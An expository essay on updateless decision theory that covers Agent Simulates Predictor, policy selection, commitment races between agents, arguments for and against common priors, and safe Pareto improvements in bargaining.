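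Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem from 2011, shows how calculating can cost an agent money. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in a second, closed box if it expects the agent to take only that one. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out exactly what the predictor did. It then treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes, since that adds $1,000 either way. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can reason about the agent well enough to foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent would have got $1 million if it had settled on taking one box before working out the prediction.

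A comment under *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* points out that the agent there doesn't know that the predictor's proof system is consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a case where that argument doesn't apply. The agent knows one random bit that an otherwise stronger predictor doesn't. Whatever the bit is, the agent can take either $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that uses its knowledge of the bit to decide takes the $10 and misses the reward.

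Refusing to calculate is a poor general solution because mathematics is useful. Soto points out that if the agent knew the digit would matter only in a quiz show, it could plan to calculate the digit when the host asked, answer, and then forget it. But an agent usually doesn't know in advance which situations it will face or which facts will help.

### Choosing after a little thought

Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, much as a market improves its prices when traders profit from bad ones. An agent that has n steps of computation available proceeds like this:

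1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), which might be the logarithm of n. With a million steps available, that is about 20, taking logarithms to base 2.
2. Using the rough beliefs it has at that point, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later, better beliefs as input and returns an act.
3. It runs the inductor for all n steps, gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen program, and does what the program returns.

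The agent can learn the digit of π and still pay, because it chose to pay before it knew the digit. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it commits to one box before it can work out the prediction. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent can take both boxes a little under 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 to its expected winnings.

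The method gives a less definite answer when two such agents play each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski thought each might cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other cooperating. Each would then push the other's cooperation upwards. But this isn't an equilibrium, since a player facing such an opponent does better by cooperating slightly less. He also expected the game to change a good deal if the two agents thought for different lengths of time before choosing.

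Demski himself called the method "a dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how long the agent should think before choosing a policy. An agent that waits too long will already know the digit, but one that chooses too early may have nonsensical beliefs, since logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short run. Paying in the π mugging is worthwhile only if the agent gives "even" a probability below 10/11. An agent whose early beliefs gave "even" a probability of 95% would adopt a policy of refusing, and would stick to it even after calculating that the digit was odd and that it had missed $1,000.

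The agent could choose to wait and decide later, but its early beliefs would have to be good enough for it to recognise how bad they are. A reader suggested adding a stage in which the agent uses even earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. Soto replied that each extra stage gives more protection against harmful knowledge but also makes the first decision depend on worse beliefs. He thinks no general solution exists, because "too early" just means having updated on too little and "too late" means having updated on too much.

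Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, still describe such an agent's prior as "terrible". They add that the agent needs probabilities for its own future belief states to plan for what it might later believe, but a full description of any such state is far longer than any statement it has yet considered. They describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that extends the agent's beliefs to these long statements, and conjecture that with some further conditions UDT 1.0 could then work for agents that are unsure of their own calculations.

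### The race to commit

When a single agent faces an Omega that has no aims of its own, choosing a policy too early is only a risk, but when several agents interact, it can also be tempting. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins.

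Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. If Alice commits before thinking about Bob, and Bob thinks about Alice before committing, then Alice is first, even if Bob lived a century earlier. Becoming updateless is a quick way to be first because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

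If both agents commit without knowing about each other, they may be unable to avoid a disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two machines each mean only to be fair and resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the machines are Alice and Bob, and each gets 0 without a deal. One agreement is worth 100 to Alice and 70 to Bob, another is worth 0 to her and 100 to him, and they can choose between the two by lottery. The Nash solution is the first agreement, with a product of 7,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery worth about 77 to each. If Alice has committed to the Nash standard and Bob to the other, he sees her demand for 100 as bullying, she sees his demand for 77 the same way, and they fight.

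Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresee this problem would be tempted to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. They would weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but also the advantage of committing early. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

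Demski reached a similar picture by asking what UDT is meant to do. An updateless agent wants to be able to move first in every game and to know how everyone else will respond. When two such agents meet, each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, and must do so without acting on anything it learns. He calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Deciding earlier is also harder, because an agent with ten possible observations and two possible acts after each must choose among 1,024 policies, whereas one that waits for its observation chooses between two acts.

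Some readers denied that updateless agents can race. One argued that an agent's program determines its decision, so calculating faster only lets the agent discover sooner what it was always going to do. Soto replies that neither agent knows the result while calculating. Alice has a reason to stop thinking and dare if she thinks that her daring makes Bob more likely to swerve, perhaps because he is roughly simulating her, but she has no reason to race if she thinks their choices are independent.

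Thinking longer has another drawback, which doesn't depend on threats. A commenter on Demski's post noted that it can make an agent too hard to predict, so others who would have cooperated with it can't tell whether they should.

Nobody seems to have a general way to stop the race. Dai included it in a 2023 list of open problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, and added that it wasn't clear the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness would work. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its writer soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still hoped his method would at least stop two slightly incompatible commitments from escalating. That would help in the example above, where the two standards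 disagree about only 7 of Bob's units.

### What an agent gains and loses by responding

All these cases involve the trade-off that Soto described in his reply to Yudkowsky. Making its action depend on a fact helps an agent respond well, but anyone who controls the fact, or predicts the response, can then steer the agent.

In Chicken, the trade-off depends on how common different kinds of opponents are. With the first payoffs given for the game (3 and 1 if only one player dares, 2 each if both swerve, 0 each in a crash), suppose Alice can either watch her opponent and do the opposite, or dare regardless. Against opponents who always dare, watching earns her 1 and daring regardless earns 0. Other opponents predict her policy and adapt to it, daring if she watches and swerving if she doesn't, so watching earns her 1 and daring regardless earns 3. Against opponents who always swerve, she gets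 3 either way. Watching is therefore better only if opponents who always dare are more than twice as common as opponents who adapt. Alice should watch if she puts the two groups at 30% and 10%, but dare regardless if she puts them at 30% and 20%. If Bob faces the same choice and also makes the second estimate, both will dare and crash.

Any rule for when to respond will contain some estimate like this, and Soto concludes that no rule can be right for every set of beliefs. An agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. Either that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, in which case others can use it to steer the agent, or the agent has fixed it in advance based on its prior. Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning still stands, because the difficulty is only in deciding what to do with the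 knowledge.

Demski and colleagues describe more exactly when UDT would use a fact. Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. It then plays a counterfactual mugging for $10 with a prize of $100. In one version, Omega bases the prize on what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. UDT then relies on the practice tosses, as it did on the record of past tosses in the joint mugging, and refuses to pay if they suggest a 95% chance of heads. In the other version, Omega awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after a run of heads then also raises the chance of a prize in worlds where the practice tosses came out differently, so UDT pays whatever it saw.

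UDT therefore uses the practice tosses exactly when Omega takes them into account in its prediction. If Bob uses some fact to predict Alice's behaviour, she does no worse by acting on that fact. If he averages over what she might have learned, acting on it may leave her worse off. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its calculations the same way, ignoring a result only when it has a good reason to. They haven't found a way to ensure this, partly because it is hard to say what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

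### Updating on calculations only

A simpler rule, which Demski considered uneasily in 2019, is to update on every calculation but stay updateless about observations. The commenter who defended this rule against Soto argued that such an agent always gains by thinking clearly, so it has no reason to commit in a hurry. The agent still pays when Omega tosses a real coin, but it refuses to pay in the π mugging and takes both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. The commenter accepted these losses because they thought such cases were rare, and added that an agent that saw one coming could bind itself in other ways, such as building another agent to act for it.

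Soto doubted that the line between observation and calculation is sharp because of the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no statement is true purely by meaning or purely by experience. The commenter answered that the line is easy to draw for a given agent, because observations arrive through some channel and everything the agent works out internally is a calculation. The commenter added that different agents needn't draw the line in the same place, since they can discuss the unclear cases.

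This answer gives a usable definition but has an odd result. If the agent calculates the digit of π itself, it refuses to pay Omega. If it reads the same digit in a printed table, it has made an observation, so it still judges policies by its earlier uncertainty and pays. An agent could therefore stay willing to pay by looking things up instead of calculating them.

The commenter also didn't see why it mattered that other agents might not respect the line, which was Soto's main worry. The payoffs in Chicken suggest why it might. Suppose agents who follow the compromise swerve when they work out that the other player has committed to daring, and also when they meet each other. If a share b of the population ignores its calculations and commits to daring, a darer averages 3(1 − b) and a follower of the compromise averages b + 2(1 − b) = 2 − b. Daring has the higher average whenever b is below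 one half, so if everyone follows the compromise, each agent has a reason to stop.

The compromise still protects the agent from crashing, which may be worth the loss. Soto's remaining objection is to the suggestion that the agent could bind itself by other means when it needs to. The agent would have to choose that commitment before doing the relevant thinking, so it might choose badly.

### Bargaining before or after the evidence

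Economists have studied a related question about timing, using agents who know each other's beliefs. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) considers experts who want the same outcome but have different priors about how to get it, and compares agreeing on a plan before some data arrive with bargaining afterwards. In both cases the experts reach the Nash bargaining solution.

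In a version of their main example, Alice and Bob must decide whether to replace a standard treatment, worth 0, with procedure A or procedure B. The better procedure would be worth 2 and the worse one −3. Alice is 90% sure that A is better, and Bob is 90% sure that B is. They will see the result of a trial that identifies the better procedure with probability 75%, whether that is A or B.

Suppose they wait for the result and it favours A. Bob's probability that A is better rises from 10% to 25%, so he values A at 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 and vetoes it. If the result favours B, Alice vetoes B for the same reason. Either way they keep the standard treatment and get 0. If they agree beforehand to adopt whichever treatment the trial favours, the plan is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 whichever treatment is better, so it beats waiting in both cases.

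Bob would accept A after seeing the result only if that result were at least 13.5 times as likely if A is better as if B is. The advance plan requires a ratio of only 1.5, and the ratio here is 3. In general, the Nash solution gives more weight to whoever expects to gain less from a proposal, so late bargaining favours the expert who is most sceptical of the new evidence. A plan made in advance shifts weight towards the expert who predicted the evidence better, as in Critch's rule. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that with two possible states, informative data, differing priors and a smooth enough range of treatments, some plan fixed in advance does better in both states than bargaining afterwards. With more states, they show that late bargaining between two experts is inefficient if the experts disagree enough about which data to expect.

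As with the cake, the plan needs enforcement if Bob updates but not if he is updateless, because by his prior the plan is still worth 0.75 after the trial favours A. The plan also isn't the kind of bet Gilboa and colleagues wanted to exclude, because Alice and Bob both gain under any belief they might share. This is probably the best case for fixing a policy early.

But it supports making a joint plan early only in the sense of "early" that still comes after an agent has done much of its thinking. The experts already know each other's priors, agree on how reliable the trial is, and can list every result it might have. Agents in a commitment race know none of this about each other, and each commits alone.

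London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, make a case for waiting. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. If they split it at once, each gets half. If they first consider why they want it, they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have all of what they value. If their interests don't overlap at all, each gets twice the payoff of an even split. If the baker had already committed to refusing anything less than half of the whole fruit, that commitment might have blocked the trade.

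Their theorem states that in a symmetric Nash bargain, both parties can expect to gain by refining their values first, as long as they might turn out to care about different parts of the prize. It assumes that each party's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflection, and that both parties have the same beliefs about where reflection may lead. It also assumes that reflecting does not itself lower either party's payoff or change the disagreement point.

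The proof also assumes that discovering new options never lowers a party's Nash payoff, which isn't true in general. Suppose Alice and Bob's best agreement was worth 75 to each, and they then discovered one worth 100 to her and 70 to him. Nash bargaining would select the new agreement because it raises the product of their payoffs from 5,625 to 7,000, and Bob would lose 5. The theorem may well still hold in symmetric cases, since neither party knows beforehand whom the new options will favour. But an agent that expected them to favour the other party would have a reason not to look for them.

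The fixed disagreement point matters more for commitment races. Suppose the baker can take half the orange now, worth 50, or reflect and get 100 unless the arborist uses the delay to commit to a demand that leaves the baker only 10. Reflecting is better if the probability of that commitment is below 5/9, about 56%. London and Mohseni recognise that information can hurt a player because of how opponents respond. Their result concerns the value of reflection when the other party doesn't exploit the delay.

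### What would decide the question

The two results are compatible. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's experts gain by planning before they see facts that neither of them controls, and London and Mohseni's bargainers gain by thinking before they agree on anything. An agent could do both by reflecting on its values and the other party's beliefs, agreeing on a plan, and only then looking at the data. This approach would go wrong if the other party committed while the agent was still reflecting.

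How long an agent should think therefore depends on how other agents respond to its thinking, and on whether it can judge this before it has thought very much. Soto expects that most deliberation is safe and that other intelligent agents will notice this too. An agent might learn, for instance, that whole areas of mathematics or medicine are harmless to study because no other agent's policy depends on whether it has studied them. He worries about an agent that notices the race early, while its beliefs on such matters are still wild. Macé and colleagues' open-minded agents could revise a bad early commitment, but the commitment would be less firm as a result.

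Knowing which kind of agent lasts longer would also help. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on a bet with a high expected value, and updating agents to those who stake only part of their wealth and so survive a run of losses. But an agent that always responds may lose most of what it has to bullies, and he doesn't know which effect is stronger. Replying in 2024 or later to the reader who had proposed an extra stage, Demski no longer looked for a formula and thought it better to find a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. His concern was that an agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that people don't believe exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

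## Do agents need a shared prior, and would they come to have one?

Whether Alice should watch her opponent in Chicken or dare regardless depends on the probability her prior assigns to stubborn opponents. If Bob started from the same prior, they would assign the same probabilities to the same possibilities. Agents don't need a shared prior to favour the same policy, and having one doesn't always keep them from crashing in Chicken. But it would remove the difficulty behind Demski's argument about separate veils, so it matters whether rational agents must share a prior and, if not, whether they would come to share one.

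### The common prior assumption

Economists usually assume a common prior. Harsanyi defended this assumption in the late 1960s, and Demski rejects it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) reports Harsanyi's argument that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann later defended the assumption himself, counting even a person's upbringing and genetic makeup as information. This makes the assumption harder to refute but less useful to an updateless agent. The more of Alice's outlook counts as information, the more she has to set aside to reach the common prior, and the harder it is to say what that prior contains.

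Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, which most of them use, each decision-maker's preferences determine both. The question is especially awkward for updateless agents, because their choices alone can't separate probabilities from utilities. If Alice and Bob may want different things, it is hard to see why they must share a prior.

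Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguishes two ways to understand the prior in Aumann's models. On the first reading, the prior is only a convenient way to represent what people now believe about the world and each other. Nobody ever held it, and the claim that people share it has no clear meaning. On the second, people actually started from the prior. Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and finds the assumption of a common prior problematic there too. The first criticism doesn't apply to an updateless agent, because it uses its prior every time it judges a policy. Alice and Bob then either have the same prior or don't, but the assumption that they do still needs a justification.

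Hellman mentions a more practical defence of assuming common priors, which is that without them "anything is possible" and a theorist can generate almost any outcome. That makes the assumption attractive to theorists, but it doesn't give Alice any reason to think that Bob shares her prior.

Alice couldn't easily find out by questioning Bob whether they had ever shared a prior. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers what people believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any fixed number of levels. In finite models, a common prior constrains these beliefs no more than the much weaker assumption that everyone's prior allows the same possibilities. So if Alice's and Bob's priors allow the same possibilities, she could question him through a hundred levels and their answers would still be consistent with a common prior, even if they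 had never had one.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by asking where priors come from. He imagines that before Alice had her prior, she had a "pre-prior", which describes what she thinks about the processes that give people their priors, such as genes and culture. He then requires her prior to be what she would get by updating the pre-prior on the fact that nature gave her and Bob these particular priors. For any event E,

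q(E | Alice has prior a, Bob has prior b) = a(E)

where q is Alice's pre-prior. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality.

Suppose Alice's prior gives tails a probability of 50% and Bob's gives it 5%. The condition requires Alice's pre-prior to give tails 50% if nature assigned the priors this way round, and 5% if nature switched them. So Alice must believe that the assignment of priors is correlated with the coin. If she thinks nature assigned the priors independently of the coin, the two figures must be equal, so the two priors must give tails the same probability.

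Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his prior would have favoured a smaller universe only if a smaller universe had been more likely, and that the other's prior is related to the truth only to the extent that it varies with his own. That is hard to believe if their priors differ because of genes, since which of two sisters inherits a gene for optimism doesn't depend on which of them has more reason to be optimistic.

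The argument concerns the consistency of one agent's beliefs, so it doesn't assume that Alice and Bob have the same pre-prior. The dispute is over whether a rational agent has to be pre-rational. Alice might say that if nature had given her Bob's prior, the coin would still have been fair and she would have been wrong about it. This sounds sensible, but it breaks the condition, because her pre-prior then gives tails 50% where the condition requires 5%. Hanson accepts that someone is not pre-rational in his sense if she reasonably believes that a crazy programmer would have given her crazy beliefs. Against Hanson, Yudkowsky holds that learning of a bias in the process that produced a prior isn't automatically a reason to give the prior up, since every chain of justification includes a biased step somewhere. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski says that Hanson's argument is not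 clearly right, but would strongly support the common prior assumption if it were.

Even if Alice and Bob both accepted the argument, they would learn only that at least one of them must change their prior. Any probability of tails satisfies the condition if they both hold it, so they could still disagree about whether to settle on 50%, 5% or something in between. An updateless agent might also treat its own prior as something it has learned, and judge policies by its pre-prior. But Hanson doesn't require pre-priors to be common, so Alice and Bob could disagree in their pre-priors too.

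### Aumann's agreement theorem

The best-known result about common priors is Aumann's theorem that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Posteriors are the probabilities people have after updating on what they have learned. They are common knowledge when both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

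The proof starts from the smallest set of possible worlds that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the real one. Alice's information divides this set into groups of worlds that she can't tell apart. Her posterior for the event must be the same number, x, in every group, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The prior probability of the event, given the whole set, is an average of her posteriors across the groups, so it is also x. Bob's information divides the set differently, but the same reasoning shows that this probability equals his posterior, y. Since they share a prior, x equals y.

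Two agents with a shared prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely worlds, and the event happens in worlds 1 and 4. Alice learns whether the real world is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is world 4. In world 1, Alice gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But Bob can't rule out world 3, where Alice wouldn't know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. If they announce their figures, they soon agree. Bob's announcement of 1/3 rules out world 4, so Alice would now say 0 if they were in world 3. When she repeats 1/2 instead, Bob rules out world 3 and moves to 1/2.

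Aumann's agreement theorem can't make updateless agents agree, because it assumes the shared prior that is in question and concerns posteriors, which an updateless agent doesn't use to judge policies. In the joint mugging, Alice and Bob have the same posteriors once they have both seen the coin land heads, but they still disagree about whether to pay. Aumann says that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the differences between their priors are "innate".

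The theorem may be evidence against the common prior assumption. People who respect each other's opinions often disagree openly, which they shouldn't do if they share a prior. Morris considered this perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption. Aumann thought it inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic mistakes in reasoning.

Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds that Aumann's proof also requires common knowledge of which prior the two people share. Without this, two people can have the same prior and common knowledge of each other's posteriors, and still disagree. The idea that rational people with the same evidence believe the same things doesn't justify this requirement, since it doesn't imply that they know what their shared prior is.

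The same gap would cause trouble for Alice and Bob. Suppose they share a prior, but it gives only a small probability to meeting anyone else who has it. Each then chooses a policy as if the other probably had a different prior. They could miss an agreement that both would have wanted if they had known their priors were the same.

### Would experience bring them together?

Agents might come to share a prior by living in the same world, even if reason alone doesn't give them one. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) notes that economists most often justify the common prior assumption this way, and tests the idea in a simple model of Bayesian learning. A later version of the paper, *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, reports that substantial disagreement can remain however much two people observe.

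Shared experience removes a disagreement only if the two people already agree well enough about what the experience means. For example, Alice and Bob want to know whether some claim is true, and a witness answers the question thousands of times, saying yes 80% of the time. Either the claim is true and the witness is right 80% of the time, or it is false and the witness is right only 20% of the time. More answers won't help, because both explanations predict the same pattern. If Alice's prior made the first explanation nine times as likely as the second, and Bob's made it twice as likely, she ends up 90% sure of the claim and he 67% sure.

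*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains the most ambitious recent results in favour of convergence. Its agents predict both their own actions and their observations, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. If an agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the other agents are also learning and their behaviour never stabilises.

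The condition is hard to meet when several agents predict one another, because each agent's prior has to include universes where the others are reasoning about it. The paper shows that it holds for idealised agents whose prior covers every computable universe and favours simpler ones. It uses a mathematical construction called a reflective oracle to let these agents reason about one another without circularity. The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely the others' choices match its own.

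The agents' predictions converge here because the agents interact, but their priors stay the same. An updateless agent could adopt the policy of learning about others in this way and acting on what it learns. But it has to judge that policy by its prior before the learning starts, and in Chicken such a policy encourages the other player to bully it. So the theorem doesn't show that two updateless agents will choose compatible policies in advance.

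One of the paper's results does apply before any interaction. A universe takes less information to describe if its agents resemble one another, so a prior that favours simple universes also favours universes with similar agents. The paper proves that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its surroundings, which may include other agents. This gives the agent a reason to expect others to act as it does, even before it meets them. However, the theorem guarantees only that this information is greater than zero. The correlation may still be far too weak to make cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

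Two agents that both favour simplicity can have different priors, because how simple something is depends on the language that describes it. If a universe takes ten more bits to describe in Bob's language than in Alice's, his prior gives it about a thousandth of the weight that hers does. For an agent that updates, ten observations that are each twice as likely in that universe as elsewhere would cancel this difference. In cases like Lizard World, an updateless agent keeps the original weights.

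A common origin may do more than argument or experience to give agents a shared prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of several AIs built from the same base model, which are alike because the same process created them. Such agents might well have nearly the same prior, and know it. Origin would help less with machines from different developers, and hardly at all with agents that evolved on different planets.

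### Soto's estimate

In a 2024 post on updatelessness, Soto asks whether most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, whether that degree would be high, and whether they could all step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance to trade with agents they can't affect. He also asks whether those that meet would easily coordinate on Pareto optimal outcomes from the start, without falling into commitment races. He says none of this looks very likely (more than 80%), and he would go further and call it unlikely (less than 50%). Replying to a reader, he added that handshakes between agents in direct contact might be among the most likely of these possibilities.

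These figures are Soto's own judgement and don't come from a model. They rest partly on his argument, described earlier with the game of Go, that coordinating gets harder as agents get more capable. A superintelligence knows more game theory than a person, but most of the value of its commitments depends on the reactions of agents as sophisticated as itself, so it may be as unsure about its commitments as people are about theirs. Agents might also start with different priors, or reach different conclusions because they thought about things in a different order. Soto says he has read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on compatible beliefs or notions of fairness.

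Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the opposing view that superintelligences would surely be clever enough to reach Pareto optimal outcomes and carry out handshakes easily. It is generally sensible to expect a superintelligence to solve problems that look impossible to us. One reader added that agents who agreed on how to resolve conflicts of interest wouldn't need to predict every detail of one another's thinking.

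Soto mentions an exception to his own argument that may be the crux. If Go had a winning strategy that a program in our universe could carry out, a player using it couldn't be beaten by a more intelligent opponent. The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other seems to have a similar limit on how much intelligence helps, since even a much cleverer program can't exploit FairBot. Nobody has found such a limit for Chicken or for dividing a prize. Soto's pessimism is therefore more convincing for bargaining than for simple cooperation, and his estimate depends on how often superintelligences would have to bargain.

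Another reader pointed out that agents can choose to be hard to predict. They can base their choices on quantum random numbers, which even an opponent with vastly more computing power can't predict, and commitments bring an advantage only if others can predict them better than chance. Being unpredictable might discourage bullies, but it would also make it harder for agents to cooperate by predicting each other.

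### Improvements that don't need a shared prior

If Alice and Bob can't expect to share a prior, they can still look for changes that both would accept whatever their priors are. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such changes in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to send an army. An unarmed country loses 5 to an armed one, and arming is better whatever the other country does, so by default both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

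The countries can do better by agreeing on new instructions. Neither commission may use an army, and each must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one. The table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| Outcome | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions must value it | Without armies, as the countries value it |
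|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

From the commissions' point of view, the unarmed game has the same payoffs as the armed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If so, the commissions demand and yield as they would have with armies, but if both demand, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The change is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning it is certain to leave every party at least as well off, however they would have played the original game.

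The advantage over an ordinary deal is clearest when both sides are optimistic. Suppose each country plans to demand the desert and is 90% sure that the other will yield. Each values the armed game at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so it would reject a coin toss for the desert, which is worth 1. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that such disagreements about what would happen by default can block every ordinary agreement in Chicken. But each country values the unarmed game at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so both accept the new instructions, as would a country that was only 50% sure.

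Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem" and recommend comparing games without solving it. One game is safely better than another if it turns out better in every case that the assumptions allow, so nobody has to assign probabilities to those cases. An updateless agent would approve switching to the safely better game from behind its own veil, whatever its prior beliefs about the other players, as long as its prior supports the assumption that players will play the two games the same way.

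Because of that assumption, the commissions must treat a harmless clash as a war. If they used the countries' real payoffs, each commission would do better by demanding, whatever the other did. Both would then always demand, and each country would get 1, so a country that had expected 1.5 from the armed game would refuse.

Players who act for themselves can't give such instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have them play a "token game", in which they choose meaningless labels after committing to act in the real game according to the result. The token game must have the same structure as the original when measured by the players' real payoffs. This rules out any improvement in ordinary Chicken, where the payoffs are 3 and 1 when only one player dares. Neither of these outcomes can become better for one player without becoming worse for the other, so both must stay the same. That fixes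 the scale of each player's payoffs, so the crash must stay at 0. Letting the players destroy some of their own winnings or pay each other helps in some games, but not in this one. If they can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

### What safe improvements leave undecided

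The new instructions don't settle who gets the desert. If Bobbesia would have yielded to Aliceland's army, it now yields to Aliceland's unarmed leader. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, considers this an advantage in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, because the parties keep the bargaining power they had and don't need to agree on what is fair.

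They may still have to agree on which improvement to make. If the countries could choose any outcome for the case where both make demands, Aliceland might propose that it then gets the desert, for a payoff of 2 to itself and 0 to Bobbesia, and Bobbesia might propose the reverse. Both proposals are safe improvements on a war in which each country loses 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the problem of selecting between different safe improvements, and it is a bargaining problem much like the original one.

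A party may also become more aggressive once conflict is harmless. In the armed game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country averages 0.75. If the commissions behave the same way under the new instructions, each country averages 1. But if Bobbesia, no longer afraid of war, secretly had its commission always demand the desert, Aliceland's average would fall to 0.25, and it would have done better to keep its army. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that others will join only if a party makes the same demands it would have made if they had refused to take part.

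*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a version that suits agents who commit to whole policies. Each agent keeps its original program and adds a "renegotiation" rule, which replaces a bad joint outcome with a better one if the other program has a matching rule. Two programs that would have crashed in Chicken could both swerve instead and get 2 each.

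According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, its paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and pick the same improvement as the others. One condition is that each agent believes those who stay out won't bargain harder against those who take part. Agents with different priors might disagree about that. With a safe improvement, Alice and Bob don't need to agree on how the original game would go, but their priors still affect whether they take part.

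This approach also doesn't resolve the joint counterfactual mugging, where Alice and Bob disagree about a coin. Paying makes them worse off if the coin lands heads, so paying can't be better in every case. Bob needs something like the refund from Alice, and each of them has to evaluate it using their own prior.

An agent can also lose the chance to make a safe improvement by committing too early. If Alice has already committed never to renegotiate, Bob's willingness to renegotiate helps neither of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which might prevent it from adopting a "surrogate goal", a harmless extra goal that others can threaten in place of its real goals. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.
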